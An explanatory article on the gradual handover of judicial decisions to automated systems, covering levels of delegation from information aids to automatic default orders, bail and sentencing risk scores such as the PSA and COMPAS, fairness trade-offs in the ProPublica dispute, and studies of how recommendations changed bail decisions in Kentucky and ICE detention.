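# Algorithmic judges and the gradual handover of judicial decisions to automated systems

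## What it means to hand over a judicial decision

A judicial decision is handed over when actual control over the outcome of a case moves from a judge to an automated system, whether or not the law reflects the change. In most places, the law still reserves the decision for a human. Lithuania's constitution, for example, allows only judges to administer justice. The European Union's Artificial Intelligence Act of 2024 classes software as high-risk if it helps a court interpret facts or law or apply the law to the facts, and its preamble keeps the final decision with a person (Strikaitė-Latušinskaja, *AI Systems in Judicial Decision-Making*, 2025).

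Within those limits, courts already use a lot of software. Ferrari (2026) describes the judiciaries of Brazil, China and the United States as integrating it quietly, and Gentile (2026), in *Artificial Intelligence and the Crises of Judicial Power*, links the trend to growing backlogs and longer proceedings. In late 2025, researchers at Northwestern University approached 502 randomly chosen US federal judges. Of the 112 who replied, more than 60 percent had used generative AI in their judicial work, though fewer than one in four did so daily or weekly, according to LawSites' *Survey Finds Majority of Federal Judges Have Used AI in Their Work* (2026). Because only 22 percent of the judges replied, those interested in the subject may be over-represented.

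Most of this software consists of decision aids, which give a judge information, a prediction, a recommendation or a draft but formally leave the decision to the judge. There are two kinds. Fixed-formula tools apply the same written rules or numerical weights to every file, so the same inputs always give the same output. Most risk scores, which estimate how likely a person is to miss court or be rearrested, are tools of this kind. Dyevre and Shahvaroughi (2026) found in *Man and Machine* that most of these scores use older statistical methods and few use modern machine learning.

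Language models are trained on large amounts of text and produce text in response to a prompt. They can summarize a case file or write a whole judgment, but they don't use a fixed list of inputs or a formula that a judge could read and check. Their prose is fluent even when its content is false.

### The steps of a decision

A ruling consists of several acts. In an invented case, a heating firm sues a customer for $1,800, the price of a boiler repair. The customer answers that she paid $500 of it in cash and that the boiler failed again within a week.

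The judge must first find the facts: whether the cash changed hands, and whether the repair was bad or some other part broke. She must then choose the rule, perhaps one that lets a customer pay less for defective work, and apply it by deciding whether a boiler that runs for six days counts as defective. Next she must choose a remedy, such as the full sum, a reduced sum or payment by installments. Finally, she must give reasons, so that the losing party knows why they lost and an appeal court has something to review.

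Written opinions follow much the same order. Ulate (2019), in *The Ghost in the Courtroom*, lists the nature of the case, the facts, the issues, the law and reasoning, and the holding. She adds that a writer can stress facts, play them down, leave them out or add adjectives to them. Whoever writes the facts therefore influences everything that follows. If a summary omits the customer's text message about the cash, a judge who reasons faultlessly from that summary will still order the wrong amount.

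The steps also call for different kinds of work. Whether $500 changed hands is a question of fact, even if nobody can prove the answer. Whether to allow installments depends partly on what the judge thinks is fair. Dyevre and Shahvaroughi draw a similar line in criminal cases between predicting an event, such as rearrest, and deciding what to do about it. An algorithm predicts from recorded characteristics such as age and criminal history. A judge has these too, along with unrecorded information such as signs of remorse, but she is also subject to distractions such as fatigue. When deciding what to do, she may weigh deterrence or retribution, which are not part of a prediction.

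### Six levels of delegation

In *The Hidden Effects of Algorithmic Recommendations*, the economist Albright (2025) places algorithmic decision-making on a spectrum of four settings: no algorithm, a prediction, a prediction with a recommendation, and rules that dictate the outcome. Courts need a slightly more detailed scale, because software can also organize a file or write the ruling, and because some orders become binding only when nobody objects. The boiler claim can pass through six levels.

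At the lowest level of handover, the software supplies information. It sorts the file, puts the invoice and the messages on a timeline, and finds earlier cases about failed repairs. The judge still decides the claim if she reads the documents behind the timeline, but if she relies on the timeline alone, the software has decided which evidence she considers.

A prediction gives the judge an additional figure, for example that 85 percent of similar claims end in full judgment for the firm. That figure is not evidence that this customer kept her $500, and it does not determine what the court should do. The judge still decides the outcome, though the figure may affect how closely she examines the customer's story.

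With a recommendation, the judge's screen shows an action, such as "enter judgment for $1,800." Somebody decided before the case arrived that a prediction of 85 percent was high enough to justify that advice. Albright calls this a normative mapping from predictions to actions, and the same prediction is compatible with many different recommendations. A judge who examines the evidence and departs from the advice where it is wrong (an override) still decides the claim. If she follows the advice unless something stands out, the people who set the threshold decide the ordinary case. In Kentucky, judges making bail decisions already had risk predictions before the state added recommendations in 2011. Albright estimates that the lenient recommendations alone raised lenient decisions by 30 to 40 percent in marginal cases.

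A draft ruling goes further, since the language model has completed all five steps. It has found that the cash payment is unproven, picked a rule, applied it, fixed the sum and written the reasons. Whether the judge or the model decides the claim now depends largely on whether the judge forms a view before reading the draft. In *The Order of Work*, a judge's account of his own method, Schlegel has the system organize the record first. The judge then reviews that record and sets a preliminary direction with reasons before the system unlocks its drafting tools. A judge who works this way decides the boiler claim herself and gets help with the writing. If she reads the draft first and checks the file only for something that contradicts it, the model's answer stands unless she happens to find an objection. The signed ruling will look similar in both cases. Paar (2026), in *404 Justice Not Found*,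 observes that AI output presents facts, summarizes evidence and states law just as a judge does, but disputes that this resemblance makes the system a judge.

At the next level, an order stands unless someone objects. The software checks that the firm has filled in the form correctly and, under fixed rules, orders the customer to pay $1,800 unless she objects by a deadline. Nobody at the court has considered her cash payment, because she has not yet had a chance to report it. If she objects, a judge decides the case. If she does not, perhaps because she was away or did not understand the letter, she owes the full sum. Control lies with the people who wrote the rules and, if she is able to respond, with the customer.

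At the last level, the software reads both sides' evidence and gives final judgment with no human step before or after it, though it works within choices made by the people who built and configured it. Strikaitė-Latušinskaja concludes that European law currently leaves little room for this, but she also reports the case for it. The legal scholar Eugene Volokh has argued that if software could regularly beat human judges in opinion-writing competitions, people should in principle accept it as a judge. Vytautas Mizaras has suggested that small, repetitive claims with clear outcomes might one day go to an electronic judge.

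Formally, the judge decides everything up to and including the draft ruling, and the legal position changes only when an automated system issues an order without her. Actual control can shift to the system much earlier, and the court's records may not show it.

### Why formal authority and actual control separate

Economists studied this problem in firms long before courts had language models. In *Formal and Real Authority in Organizations*, Aghion and Tirole (1997) distinguish formal authority, the right to decide, from real authority, the effective control over decisions. A superior can always overrule a subordinate, but she will refrain if the subordinate knows much more than she does and wants roughly what she wants.

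In their model the superior learns what the options are worth with probability *E*, at a cost *g*(*E*) that climbs ever more steeply as *E* rises. The subordinate learns with probability *e*. An informed superior picks her own best option, worth *B*. An uninformed superior approves what the informed subordinate proposes, which is worth *αB* to her on average, where *α* lies between 0 and 1 and measures how well their interests match. Her expected payoff is

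*EB* + (1 − *E*)*eαB* − *g*(*E*).

The middle term, (1 − *E*)*e*, is the share of cases in which the subordinate has real authority. Suppose, for illustration, that the superior is a judge, the subordinate is software, and the software has a usable proposal in 95 percent of cases. If the judge masters 90 percent of her files, the software effectively decides about 10 percent of cases. If she masters only 20 percent, it decides 76 percent, even though her legal powers are the same.

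A superior who has not learned enough to judge a proposal is sensible to approve it, since she might do worse by choosing blindly. This makes it hard to stop rubber-stamping just by urging superiors not to do it. Aghion and Tirole list overload and urgency among the conditions that shift real authority to subordinates. As an example of bad timing, they cite outside members of a thesis jury, who usually have to accept the thesis if they wait until it is finished to get involved.

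The analogy is limited because software, unlike human subordinates, has no private interests and doesn't work harder when it expects its proposals to survive. For a decision aid, *α* stands for how closely its outputs match what the judge would have decided if she had known the file, and quite possibly nobody in the courthouse knows that value.

Convenience pressure may keep a judge from checking a machine's output. It is the pull to accept the output because checking it or departing from it takes more time or effort, or carries more personal risk. The judge in the boiler case never opens the customer's attachments because forty other files are waiting. In *Courts will use AI to decide cases. Then what?*, the lawyer Ehrlich (2026) thinks the pull toward machine drafts is "likely irresistible" given the caseloads, but this is a forecast rather than a measured result. Albright's results fit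 a theory in which a judge who follows a recommendation shares the blame for a bad outcome with whoever designed the recommendation, which makes agreeing personally safer.

Automation bias is the tendency to accept a machine's output even when other available evidence shows it is wrong. In the boiler case, the judge has the $500 receipt in front of her but accepts a draft that treats the sum as unpaid. Unlike convenience pressure, which can be a reasonable response to a crowded docket, automation bias is a mistake about evidence. A tired judge may well be subject to both.

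In their review of research on criminal risk assessment, Dyevre and Shahvaroughi found high rates of override and at most modest effects on pretrial and sentencing decisions. Installing a tool therefore does not prove that a court has handed over its decisions. However, the review leaves out document generation, so these reassuring findings do not extend to draft rulings.

### Clerks, proposed orders and software

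Judges delegated work long before automated systems were available. Many have law clerks, often recent graduates, who research cases and write drafts. Above the Law's *Should Judges Write Their Own Opinions* (2016) cites an estimate that as many as 95 percent of US federal judges leave the drafting of opinions to clerks. According to *How Should a Judge Be* (2016), Gulati and Posner interviewed 75 federal appellate judges and identified three types: the authoring judge, the delegating judge and the editing judge. The editing judge, whom they treat as standard, gives the clerk guidance and then edits the draft.

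Supervision can also lapse. In *Sex, Lies, And Inadequate Supervision Of Law Clerks*, Lat reports that former clerks of one federal judge told a committee that she "rarely, if ever, substantively edited" their civil orders.

Convenience pressure can lead judges to hand over decisions even when no computer is involved. Trial judges without clerks often have the winning side's lawyers write a proposed order, which the judge signs with or without changes. Ulate describes an extreme case from Alabama, in which Doyle Lee Hamm, a death row prisoner, argued that his trial lawyer had failed to present evidence of his brain damage. On Friday, December 3, 1999, the state submitted an 89-page "Proposed Memorandum Opinion" against him. The judge adopted it verbatim the following Monday, with the word "Proposed" still in it. A federal appeals court strongly criticized the shortcut in a footnote but upheld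 the order. Ulate attributes such ghostwriting to lack of time and staff. In 2008 the median state court docket held more than 1,500 non-traffic cases per judge.

American courts have had to decide how to treat findings that a judge signs but someone else writes. The US Supreme Court held in *Anderson v. City of Bessemer City* that findings adopted verbatim from the winning party "are those of the court", and that an appeal court may reverse them only for clear error. The Seventh Circuit applied that rule in *In the Matter of X-cel, Inc* (1985). The trial judge in *Anderson*, however, had explained his decision before he asked for a draft, and had reworked what he received.

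The Tennessee Supreme Court's 2014 decision in *Smith v. UHS of Lakeside, Inc.* concerns a judge who announced that the defendant had won and directed its lawyer to supply the rationale. The defendant argued that the judge made those grounds his own by later signing the order. The court disagreed, holding that courts do speak through their orders, but that this principle "presupposes the performance of the judicial act reflected in the order". A Tennessee judge who grants or denies summary judgment (a ruling without trial) must now state the grounds before inviting the winner to write them up.

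Bloomberg Law's *AI Can Assist Human Judges, but It Can't Replace Them Yet* compares AI tools to clerks, since both can help a judge digest a large file and act as a sounding board. Unlike a prosecutor, software has no interest in winning, which removes the worst feature of the Hamm case.

Using a language model to draft rulings also has disadvantages compared with relying on a clerk or lawyer. A judge chooses and instructs her clerk, and can ask him why he wrote a paragraph. If she asks a model, its answer may not describe how it produced the text. A weak clerk harms one judge's cases, but a model that misreads the rule on defective repairs may repeat the error in every court that uses it. When a lawyer openly writes a proposed order, the other side knows who wrote it and can object, but a litigant may never learn that a model wrote the draft.

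Clerks have limited hours, but software can draft a decision for every file, even a small claim over a boiler. Parasuraman, Sheridan and Wickens (2000) write in *A model for types and levels of human interaction with automation* that automation "does not merely supplant but changes human activity". The judge's task changes from working out an answer to checking one.

The judge's remaining role is sign-off, which means adopting a machine's output as the court's decision, with or without checking it. Requiring sign-off in every case does not ensure that anyone has judged the case, so the question is under what conditions sign-off stops being a decision.

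## Risk scores in bail, sentencing and parole

A bail judge may see a risk score that estimates how likely a defendant is to miss court or be arrested again before trial. A sentencing judge may see one that estimates the likelihood of reoffending over several years, and parole authorities use similar scores when deciding whether to release prisoners and how to supervise them.

These tools are still in use. The best documented is the Public Safety Assessment (PSA), a formula for bail decisions. Arizona, Kentucky, New Jersey and Utah have adopted it statewide, according to Advancing Pretrial Policy & Research, the organization that trains courts to use it (*About the Public Safety Assessment*). In October 2025, the Center for Effective Public Policy counted at least 35 California counties using it (*Smart Justice*, 2025). For parole, California's corrections department has a separate score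 that predicts a felony arrest within three years of release, according to a state report quoted by BizPac Review (2026). The Wisconsin Department of Corrections says on an undated page that it uses COMPAS, a commercial tool, to assess offenders and plan their supervision.

### Scoring a defendant

The philanthropy Arnold Ventures developed the PSA from about 750,000 cases in roughly 300 US jurisdictions. Researchers chose the nine recorded facts that best predicted what people did after release. Dyevre and Shahvaroughi report that the weights appear to come from logistic regression, a standard method for estimating the odds of a yes-or-no event, and were rounded to whole numbers. The PSA needs no interview, so it leaves out the defendant's job, home and family.

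It predicts three outcomes separately. "Failure to appear" means the person misses a hearing and the court responds with a warrant or something similar. "New criminal arrest" covers any arrest during pretrial release, including one by citation or summons. "New violent criminal arrest" covers only arrests for violent offenses.

Suppose police arrest a 22-year-old man for shoplifting. He has another charge pending and one misdemeanor conviction, missed one hearing last year, and has never been sentenced to incarceration. The point tables in Advancing Pretrial Policy & Research's *Public Safety Assessment* (2020) give him the following scores. A dash means the factor does not count toward that outcome.

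| Factor | Failure to appear | New arrest | New violent arrest |
|---|---|---|---|
| Age 22 or younger | – | 2 | – |
| Current offense not violent | – | – | 0 |
| Charge pending at arrest | 1 | 3 | 1 |
| Prior misdemeanor conviction | – | 1 | – |
| No prior felony conviction | – | 0 | – |
| Prior conviction of either kind | 1 | – | 1 |
| No prior violent conviction | – | 0 | 0 |
| One missed hearing in past two years | 2 | 1 | – |
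| No older missed hearing | 0 | – | – |
| No prior sentence to incarceration | – | 0 | – |
| **Total points** | **4** | **7** | **2** |
| **Reported result** | **4 out of 6** | **5 out of 6** | **No violence flag** |

The last row comes from a second set of tables, which convert the first two totals to scales from 1 to 6 and the third to a yes-or-no "violence flag." On the arrest scale, for example, 7 or 8 points become a score of 5.

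A score describes a group of people with similar records. In national data presented by the Center for Effective Public Policy, 73 percent of people with an appearance score of 4 never failed to appear in court. The shoplifter's arrest score of 5 is the second-worst on the scale, but 55 percent of people with that score in the same data had no new arrest.

Small changes in the record can change the score. If the arrest had come just after his 23rd birthday, he would have two fewer points and an arrest score of 4. The score would drop by the same amount if the missed hearing turned out to be three years old instead of one. Advancing Pretrial Policy & Research (2025) forbids courts to calculate scores by hand, to avoid human error, but software can still produce a wrong score from a wrong date. Someone still has to read the criminal history and confirm the missed hearings, and the Center for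 Effective Public Policy lists both tasks among the common difficulties in using the tool.

### From a score to a recommendation

Each jurisdiction turns the PSA's scores into recommendations with its own table, often called a release conditions matrix, which matches each pair of scores to a level of supervision. The scores themselves include no recommendation for release, detention or any condition.

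Jurisdictions treat the shoplifter's two scores differently. In Montana Courts' *Montana Pretrial Release Conditions Matrix* (2026), an appearance score of 4 and an arrest score of 5 put him at Release Level 2, which means court reminders and a check-in with a case manager at least once a month. Tuolumne County (2024), in California, puts the same scores at Release Level 3, and the City of New Orleans' undated *Decision-Making Matrix* puts them at Risk Level 4. These levels are not directly comparable, since Montana has three and New Orleans has five, but the cutoffs also differ. The birthday that lowers his arrest score from 5 to 4 would move him down a level in Tuolumne County but leave his level unchanged in Montana.

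Local rules can also supplement the scores. In New Orleans, a violence flag automatically raises a defendant's level by one, while in Montana it gives the judge discretion to add a financial condition. Montana places anyone charged with assaulting a partner or family member at Level 2 or above, even if the scores alone would put them at Level 1. According to a footnote to the Montana table, the conditions reflect how an advisory committee allocated the state's pretrial resources. A judge who treats "Level 2" as a scientific finding about a defendant therefore also adopts the committee's views on public safety and how to allocate resources.

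### COMPAS and what outsiders can check

COMPAS, short for Correctional Offender Management Profiling for Alternative Sanctions, dates from 1998 and belongs to the company equivant, formerly Northpointe. It has separate scales for pretrial misconduct, general reoffending and violent reoffending. It uses more personal information than the PSA, such as employment, housing and drug use. In 2016 the Wisconsin Supreme Court allowed sentencing judges to consider COMPAS scores if they came with warnings.

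The company has published some of the method. Its guide for practitioners describes the violence scale as a weighted combination of current age, age at first arrest, past violence, past noncompliance, and education and work history. Documentation is otherwise limited, so outside researchers have had to reconstruct the formula. Dyevre and Shahvaroughi conclude from these attempts that COMPAS probably resembles a simple additive model, in which each item raises or lowers the total by a fixed amount.

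If so, COMPAS may be no more sophisticated than the PSA. But a defense lawyer can recompute a PSA score in a few minutes and show the judge which items affected it. With COMPAS, she can check whether the questionnaire answers are true, but not how much each one contributed to the score.

Dyevre and Shahvaroughi found only one working machine learning tool, used for parole in Pennsylvania and built on a random forest, which combines the results of many decision trees. Findings are mixed on whether machine learning predicts crime better than older methods. It tends to help most with rich data such as images or text, while a criminal record typically contains only a short list of facts.

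### How well the scores predict

Accuracy, the share of correct predictions, is a poor measure when the predicted event is uncommon. In the national PSA data, 98 percent of people without a violence flag and 92 percent of those with one had no new violent arrest. A tool that predicted "no violent arrest" for everybody would therefore be right more than 90 percent of the time, but a judge could not use it to identify who was at higher risk.

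Researchers usually report a risk score's area under the curve (AUC). This is the probability that a randomly chosen released person who was arrested again had a higher score than a randomly chosen released person who was not, with ties counting as half. Random guessing gives 0.5 and perfect ranking gives 1.

Dyevre and Shahvaroughi collect the results of several systematic reviews. Desmarais and colleagues (2021) examined six pretrial tools, including the PSA and COMPAS, and found AUCs from 0.64 to 0.73. This means that when comparing a person who had the outcome being predicted with one who didn't, the tools ranked the pair wrongly 27 to 36 percent of the time. For nine tools used in sentencing, Fazel and colleagues (2022) found AUCs from 0.42 (worse than chance) to 0.82. The range narrowed to 0.57–0.75 in studies of more than 500 people, so small samples probably explain some of the extremes.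 The scores have some predictive value, but they leave considerable uncertainty about any single case.

An AUC measures only how well a tool ranks defendants by risk. If a programmer halved every predicted probability, the AUC would stay the same because the order of the defendants would not change, even though every probability shown to the judge would be wrong. Few validation studies report calibration, which measures whether predicted probabilities match actual reoffending rates. If a tool is well calibrated, about 10 percent of people with a predicted risk of 10 percent will reoffend.

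In Montana, the share of people who appeared in court falls steadily from score 1 to score 6, as it should. However, Montana Courts report that only 53 percent of people with an appearance score of 5 avoided a failure-to-appear warrant in cases closed from 2023 to 2025, while the national figure for the same score is 69 percent. A Montana judge who relied on the national figure would badly underestimate the risk. Montana largely solves this problem by printing its own rates on the table, but a court that has never checked its local results can't do the same.

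Someone must also choose a threshold, the point at which a probability becomes a label such as "high risk." A county that sets it at 20 percent will flag more of the people who would reoffend than a county that sets it at 45 percent, but it will also flag many more people who would not. A statistician can estimate how many errors of each kind to expect, but deciding how many needless detentions are worth one prevented crime is a moral and political question, and the answer may differ between shoplifting and armed robbery.

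The scores predict arrests or convictions, which depend on what victims report and where police patrol as well as on the crimes people commit. Missed hearings are easier to count because the court records them itself, and Dyevre and Shahvaroughi place more confidence in studies that use such outcomes.

### The ProPublica dispute and the limits of fairness

In May 2016 the news organization ProPublica published *Machine Bias*, an investigation of COMPAS scores in Broward County, Florida. Its reporters compared the scores with later arrests and concluded that the tool was biased against black defendants. Among people who did not reoffend, black defendants had received a higher-risk label almost twice as often as white defendants. Northpointe replied that COMPAS predicted reoffending equally well for both groups, so a given rating corresponded to about the same likelihood of reoffending regardless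 of race.

Both claims could be true because they concern different quantities. ProPublica looked at two error rates. The false positive rate (FPR) is the share of people without a new arrest who were labeled high-risk, and the false negative rate (FNR) is the share of people with a new arrest who were labeled low-risk. Northpointe used the positive predictive value (PPV), which is the share of people labeled high-risk who go on to have a new arrest. A tool with the same PPV in every group satisfies "predictive parity."

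A short calculation shows how these quantities constrain each other. Let *b* be a group's base rate, the share of its members who have a new arrest. The tool correctly labels some of them high-risk, and they make up *b*(1 − FNR) of the whole group. For every correct high-risk label there are (1 − PPV)/PPV mistaken ones, so the people with mistaken labels make up *b*(1 − FNR)(1 − PPV)/PPV of the group. All of them belong to the share without a new arrest, which is 1 − *b*. Dividing by that share gives the false positive rate:

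FPR = [*b*/(1 − *b*)] × [(1 − PPV)/PPV] × (1 − FNR).

If two groups have the same positive predictive value (PPV) and false negative rate (FNR) but different base rates, their false positive rates must differ. For example, two invented groups of 1,000 people each could both have a PPV of 60 percent and an FNR of 35 percent, but their false positive rates would differ if their base rates did.

| | Group A | Group B |
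|---|---|---|
| Base rate | 50% | 40% |
| People with a new arrest | 500 | 400 |
| Correctly labeled high-risk | 325 | 260 |
| Wrongly labeled high-risk | 217 | 173 |
| People without a new arrest | 500 | 600 |
| **False positive rate** | **43%** | **29%** |

A high-risk label is equally reliable in Groups A and B, and the tool misses the same share of future arrests in each. Yet among people who would not have been arrested, those in Group A are about one and a half times as likely to get the label as those in Group B.

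The designers could remove this inequality only by creating another. If they cut Group A's false positive rate to 29 percent without changing its false negative rate, its PPV would rise to about 69 percent. A high-risk label would then mean a 69 percent chance of a new arrest in Group A and 60 percent in Group B, and a judge who treated the labels alike would hold Group B to a stricter standard. If they instead set the false positive rate at 43 percent in both groups and kept the PPV at 60 percent, the tool would have to miss only 2.5 percent of future arrests in Group B but 35 percent in Group A. The conflict disappears if the base rates are equal or prediction is perfect, and neither is likely in a criminal court.

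The mathematics does not settle which kind of equality a court should want. A judge has good reason to want predictive parity, because she sees only the risk label and needs it to mean the same thing for everyone. Equal false positive rates matter more to a defendant who would not have reoffended but may lose his liberty because of the group he resembles.

The base rates are also open to dispute. If police arrest members of one group more readily for the same conduct, part of the gap between the groups' base rates reflects policing. A tool could then satisfy predictive parity on recorded arrests and still exaggerate that group's actual offending. Removing race from the formula does not solve the problem, because other inputs correlate with race. The PSA, for example, adds two points for being 22 or younger, and Dyevre and Shahvaroughi note that black defendants in US data tend to be younger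 than white ones. Ignoring a protected trait can also do harm, since a tool that treats women like men may overestimate women's risk.

Evidence on the tools in use is incomplete for the same reason. Desmarais and colleagues found that pretrial tools predicted about equally well across racial and ethnic groups, though three of the 11 studies found lower validity for defendants of color. Dyevre and Shahvaroughi point out that this research mostly tests predictive parity, and that tests of error rates might have given different results. A court told that its tool "predicts equally well for all groups" should ask which test the claim is based on.

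### Comparing algorithms with judges

An imperfect score might still be better than an unaided judge, who also makes mistakes. The two are hard to compare because courts observe outcomes only for the people they release. If a judge jails a defendant until trial, nobody learns whether he would have come back to court. Researchers call this the selective labels problem.

Guessing how jailed defendants would have behaved if released can bias an evaluation of the judge's decisions. For example, a judge might release one of two defendants with identical records and jail the other for threatening a witness in the corridor. A researcher who assumes both would have behaved alike, because their recorded data match, gives the judge no credit for noticing the threat. Sentencing is harder to evaluate because judges also weigh retribution, so a sentence does not reveal what the judge predicted.

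Laboratory studies avoid the problem of missing outcomes by having volunteers predict what past defendants did. People have matched the algorithms in some of these studies and done worse in others. Dressel and Farid (2018) found that laypeople did relatively well against COMPAS, but their volunteers learned after each case whether they had been right. People did considerably worse in studies without that feedback. The volunteers also saw summaries that contained only relevant facts, whereas a judge has to deal with police reports, lawyers' arguments and the defendant's manner.

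In *Human Decisions and Machine Predictions*, Kleinberg and colleagues (2018) trained a machine learning model on past bail cases from New York City. The law there required judges to consider the risk of misconduct before trial and not what the defendant deserved, which made their decisions easier to read as predictions. Strict and lenient judges received similar cases because assignment was more or less random, so the researchers could use the outcomes of people released by lenient judges to estimate what would have happened to some of those jailed by strict ones. For defendants whom even the most lenient judges jailed, the researchers ran simulations under several assumptions about what the judges might have seen.

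The study found that judges had particular trouble with high-risk defendants. They tended to release risky people who faced minor current charges and to treat low-risk people as dangerous when the current charge was serious. When stricter judges jailed more people, they drew from the whole range of predicted risk instead of starting with the riskiest. In the simulations, the model could cut crime, which here mostly means failure to appear, by up to 24.7 percent without jailing more people, or cut jailing by up to 41.9 percent without more crime. It could achieve such gains while also reducing racial disparities.

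No court has produced these large gains. The simulation assumes that the model's choices take effect, but a real judge may depart from them. Dyevre and Shahvaroughi also describe a reanalysis by Rambachan (2024), who made weaker assumptions about what judges were trying to achieve. He estimated that at least 20 percent of judges made systematic mistakes in predicting misconduct. Replacing the decisions where those mistakes occurred improved results, but whether replacing every decision also did so depended on how one weighed jailing people against misconduct.

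In one study, by contrast, the PSA would have recommended cash bail more often than judges set it. *Does AI help humans make better decisions?* (Ben-Michael, Greiner and colleagues, 2024) examined 1,891 first-arrest cases in Dane County, Wisconsin, where judges chose between cash bail and a signature bond, meaning release without a deposit. Judges saw the PSA's recommendation in a randomly selected group of cases. In the others, they set cash bail 25 percent of the time, while the PSA would have recommended it 36 percent of the time.

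The researchers asked what would have happened if the PSA's recommendation alone had decided each case. Where a judge had set cash bail, they could not know how the person would have behaved on a signature bond, so they calculated the best and worst possibilities and reported the range. The PSA alone clearly produced more false positives than the judges did, here meaning cash bail for people who would have caused no trouble without it, and it did not produce significantly fewer false negatives. For violent arrests, its overall error rate was significantly higher than the judges'. The effect on false positives was especially strong for non-white defendants. The data were interim, so the figures may change, and the researchers present the results as an illustration of their method.

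How much this counts against the PSA depends on how bad each kind of mistake is. For missed hearings, the judges did better if an unnecessary cash bail is at least 1.63 times as bad as a signature bond followed by a failure to appear. For arrests for violent crime, the threshold is only 0.35. Someone who thinks a violent crime is ten times as bad as an unnecessary cash bail has a ratio of 0.1, which is below that threshold, so for them the study does not establish that the judges did better.

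The two studies also tested different things. Kleinberg and colleagues built a model for one city and chose its thresholds so that either jailing or crime stayed constant. Ben-Michael and colleagues tested a national formula together with the table Dane County uses to turn scores into recommendations. Some of the harshness they found may come from that table, and a county that set a different cutoff for cash bail could get different results from the same scores.

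## What judges do with a score or a recommendation

Researchers have also studied how much a score or recommendation changes judges' decisions in practice, and whether it improves them. Almost all of their evidence comes from the United States.

### Adding a recommendation in Kentucky

Kentucky gave judges risk predictions before it gave them recommendations, so the two can be studied separately. From March 2011 to June 2013, the state used one fixed checklist, the Kentucky Pretrial Risk Assessment, which assigned points for factors such as missed hearings and pending cases. Totals of 0 to 5 meant low risk, 6 to 13 moderate and 14 to 24 high. Within 24 hours of a booking, a pretrial officer phoned a judge, described the defendant and the alleged incident, and could mention the risk level. The judge decided in a few minutes without hearing the points behind that level.

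Starting June 8, 2011, a new state law recommended release without money bail, or "lenient bail," for everyone at low or moderate risk. It made no recommendation for people at high risk. A judge could override the recommendation by giving the officer a reason as short as "flight risk."

The legislature was asking judges for a big change. About 90 percent of cases were low or moderate risk, but judges had been granting lenient bail in only 32 percent of cases. Albright calculates that the state would have had to recommend lenient bail only for scores below 4, instead of below 14, to match what judges already did.

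Her data cover about 131,000 initial bail decisions. She left out offenses for which the same law had police issue citations instead of making arrests, because that change would have altered the mix of defendants. She then compared low- and moderate-risk cases with high-risk cases, where judges received no new recommendation. Lenient bail rose by 15 percentage points in the first group, from a base of 31 percent, with no similar rise in the second.

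Albright also looked at cases close to the cutoff. After the law took effect, defendants just below 14 points were 12.7 percentage points more likely to get lenient bail than those just above. The gap was already 6.5 points before the law, because judges heard "moderate" for one group and "high" for the other, and people just above the cutoff more often had a felony conviction. Albright estimates that the recommendation added the other 6.2 points, an increase of about 40 percent relative to the 16 percent rate of lenient bail among defendants with a score of 14.

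The law also made the risk level a compulsory part of the phone call, so some judges may have changed their decisions because they were hearing predictions for the first time. Albright checked this at the cutoff between low and moderate risk, where the label changes but the recommendation does not. The label had 80 percent as much effect before the law as after it, which implies that judges had already been using risk levels in about 80 percent of cases. Allowing for the rest gives a range of 4.6 to 6.2 points, from which she estimates a 30 to 40 percent rise in marginal cases.

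She also examined people arrested for a misdemeanor who had no risk factors. A judge learns almost nothing from being told that such a person is low risk, yet the rate of lenient bail for this group rose by 14 to 15 points.

### Better information or less blame

Albright tests two explanations. The first is that a recommendation affects decisions only by giving the judge information about risk. If so, Kentucky's recommendations should have changed nothing, because judges already had the risk levels and the recommendations followed mechanically from them. The second is that a recommendation makes some mistakes less damaging to the judge. If she releases someone who then commits a crime, she can point out that she followed the legislature's advice, and legislators take part of the blame.

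In Albright's model, a judge who grants lenient bail expects a loss of *P*ₘ × *c*ₘ, where *P*ₘ is the chance that the defendant will miss court or be arrested again, and *c*ₘ is the damage to her reputation if either happens. If she sets money bail, she expects a loss of *P*ₔ × *c*ₔ, where *P*ₔ is the chance that he stays in jail and *c*ₔ is her loss if he does. Misconduct after money bail causes her no loss, because strictness then looks like the right decision. She chooses the option with the lower expected loss.

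Suppose, with invented numbers, that *P*ₘ is 20 percent, *c*ₘ is 10, *P*ₔ is 50 percent and *c*ₔ is 3. The judge's expected loss is 2 from lenient bail (0.2 × 10) and 1.5 from money bail (0.5 × 3), so she sets money bail. If a lenient recommendation lowers *c*ₘ to 7, her expected loss from lenient bail falls to 1.4 and she grants it, even though her estimate of the defendant's risk has not changed.

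The Kentucky results fit this second explanation, since lenient bail rose at every score from 0 to 13, but they do not prove that fear of blame was the reason. Albright's direct evidence on blame is anecdotal. She cites a report that New York judges routinely said in court that the law forced them to release people. She describes a Milwaukee district attorney who faced calls for his removal after a man released on low bail committed a lethal crime. Those calls came partly because the bail was out of line with the man's risk assessment.

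Other motives could produce the same pattern. Some judges may have thought they should respect the recommendation because it came from a statute. Overriding it also required giving a reason, a small effort that a judge on a short phone call might avoid by following the recommendation. In another abstract of the paper, Albright describes the mechanism more broadly as a change in "the cost of certain decisions," which could include both motives.

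*Algorithmic Recommendations When the Stakes Are High* (Angelova, Dobbie and Yang, 2024) studies bail judges who face competitive partisan elections. Just before an election, judges seeking another term became much more likely to follow recommendations to detain high-risk defendants. Their decisions returned to normal shortly afterward, and pretrial misconduct changed little. An approaching election makes a visible mistake more damaging to the judge without making the algorithm more accurate.

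### How the effect faded

Albright's data end in June 2013. Megan Stevenson, a law professor, had studied the same reform earlier in *Assessing Risk Assessment in Action* (2018), using more than one million criminal cases. She found that the 2011 law changed bail setting significantly but increased pretrial release only slightly. Bail setting and release can differ because some defendants pay money bail and go home anyway. Missed hearings and pretrial crime also increased.

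The share of people released without having to post bail rose by 13 percentage points in the months after the law took effect, but more than half of that gain was gone by the start of 2016, according to The Intercept (2020). Stevenson told the outlet that judges "were going back to their prior ways."

The fading in Kentucky is the opposite of what we would expect if judges always came to depend on a tool once they had it. It is also hard to reconcile with the explanation that judges follow a tool to avoid blame. The legislature's advice still offered them an excuse in 2016, but apparently fewer of them wanted to use it.

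Judges varied in how closely they followed the advice, and this affected racial disparities. In an earlier draft, Albright (2023) found that among defendants with identical risk scores, lenient recommendations widened the gap between how often black and white defendants received lenient bail.

### Removing a recommendation in immigration detention

The reverse experiment took place at US Immigration and Customs Enforcement (ICE), whose officers decide whether to detain noncitizens. They consider flight risk and danger, as bail judges do, but they answer to supervisors and lack a judge's independence.

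ICE's software could originally recommend release, detention or referral to a supervisor. On June 5, 2017, the agency removed the release option. It also cut referrals by two-thirds, and the software began recommending detention in more than nine out of ten cases. Hausman (2025), in *Risk Assessment as Policy in Immigration Detention Decisions*, compared decisions just before and after that date and found that releases fell from around 10 percent of decisions to around 5 percent.

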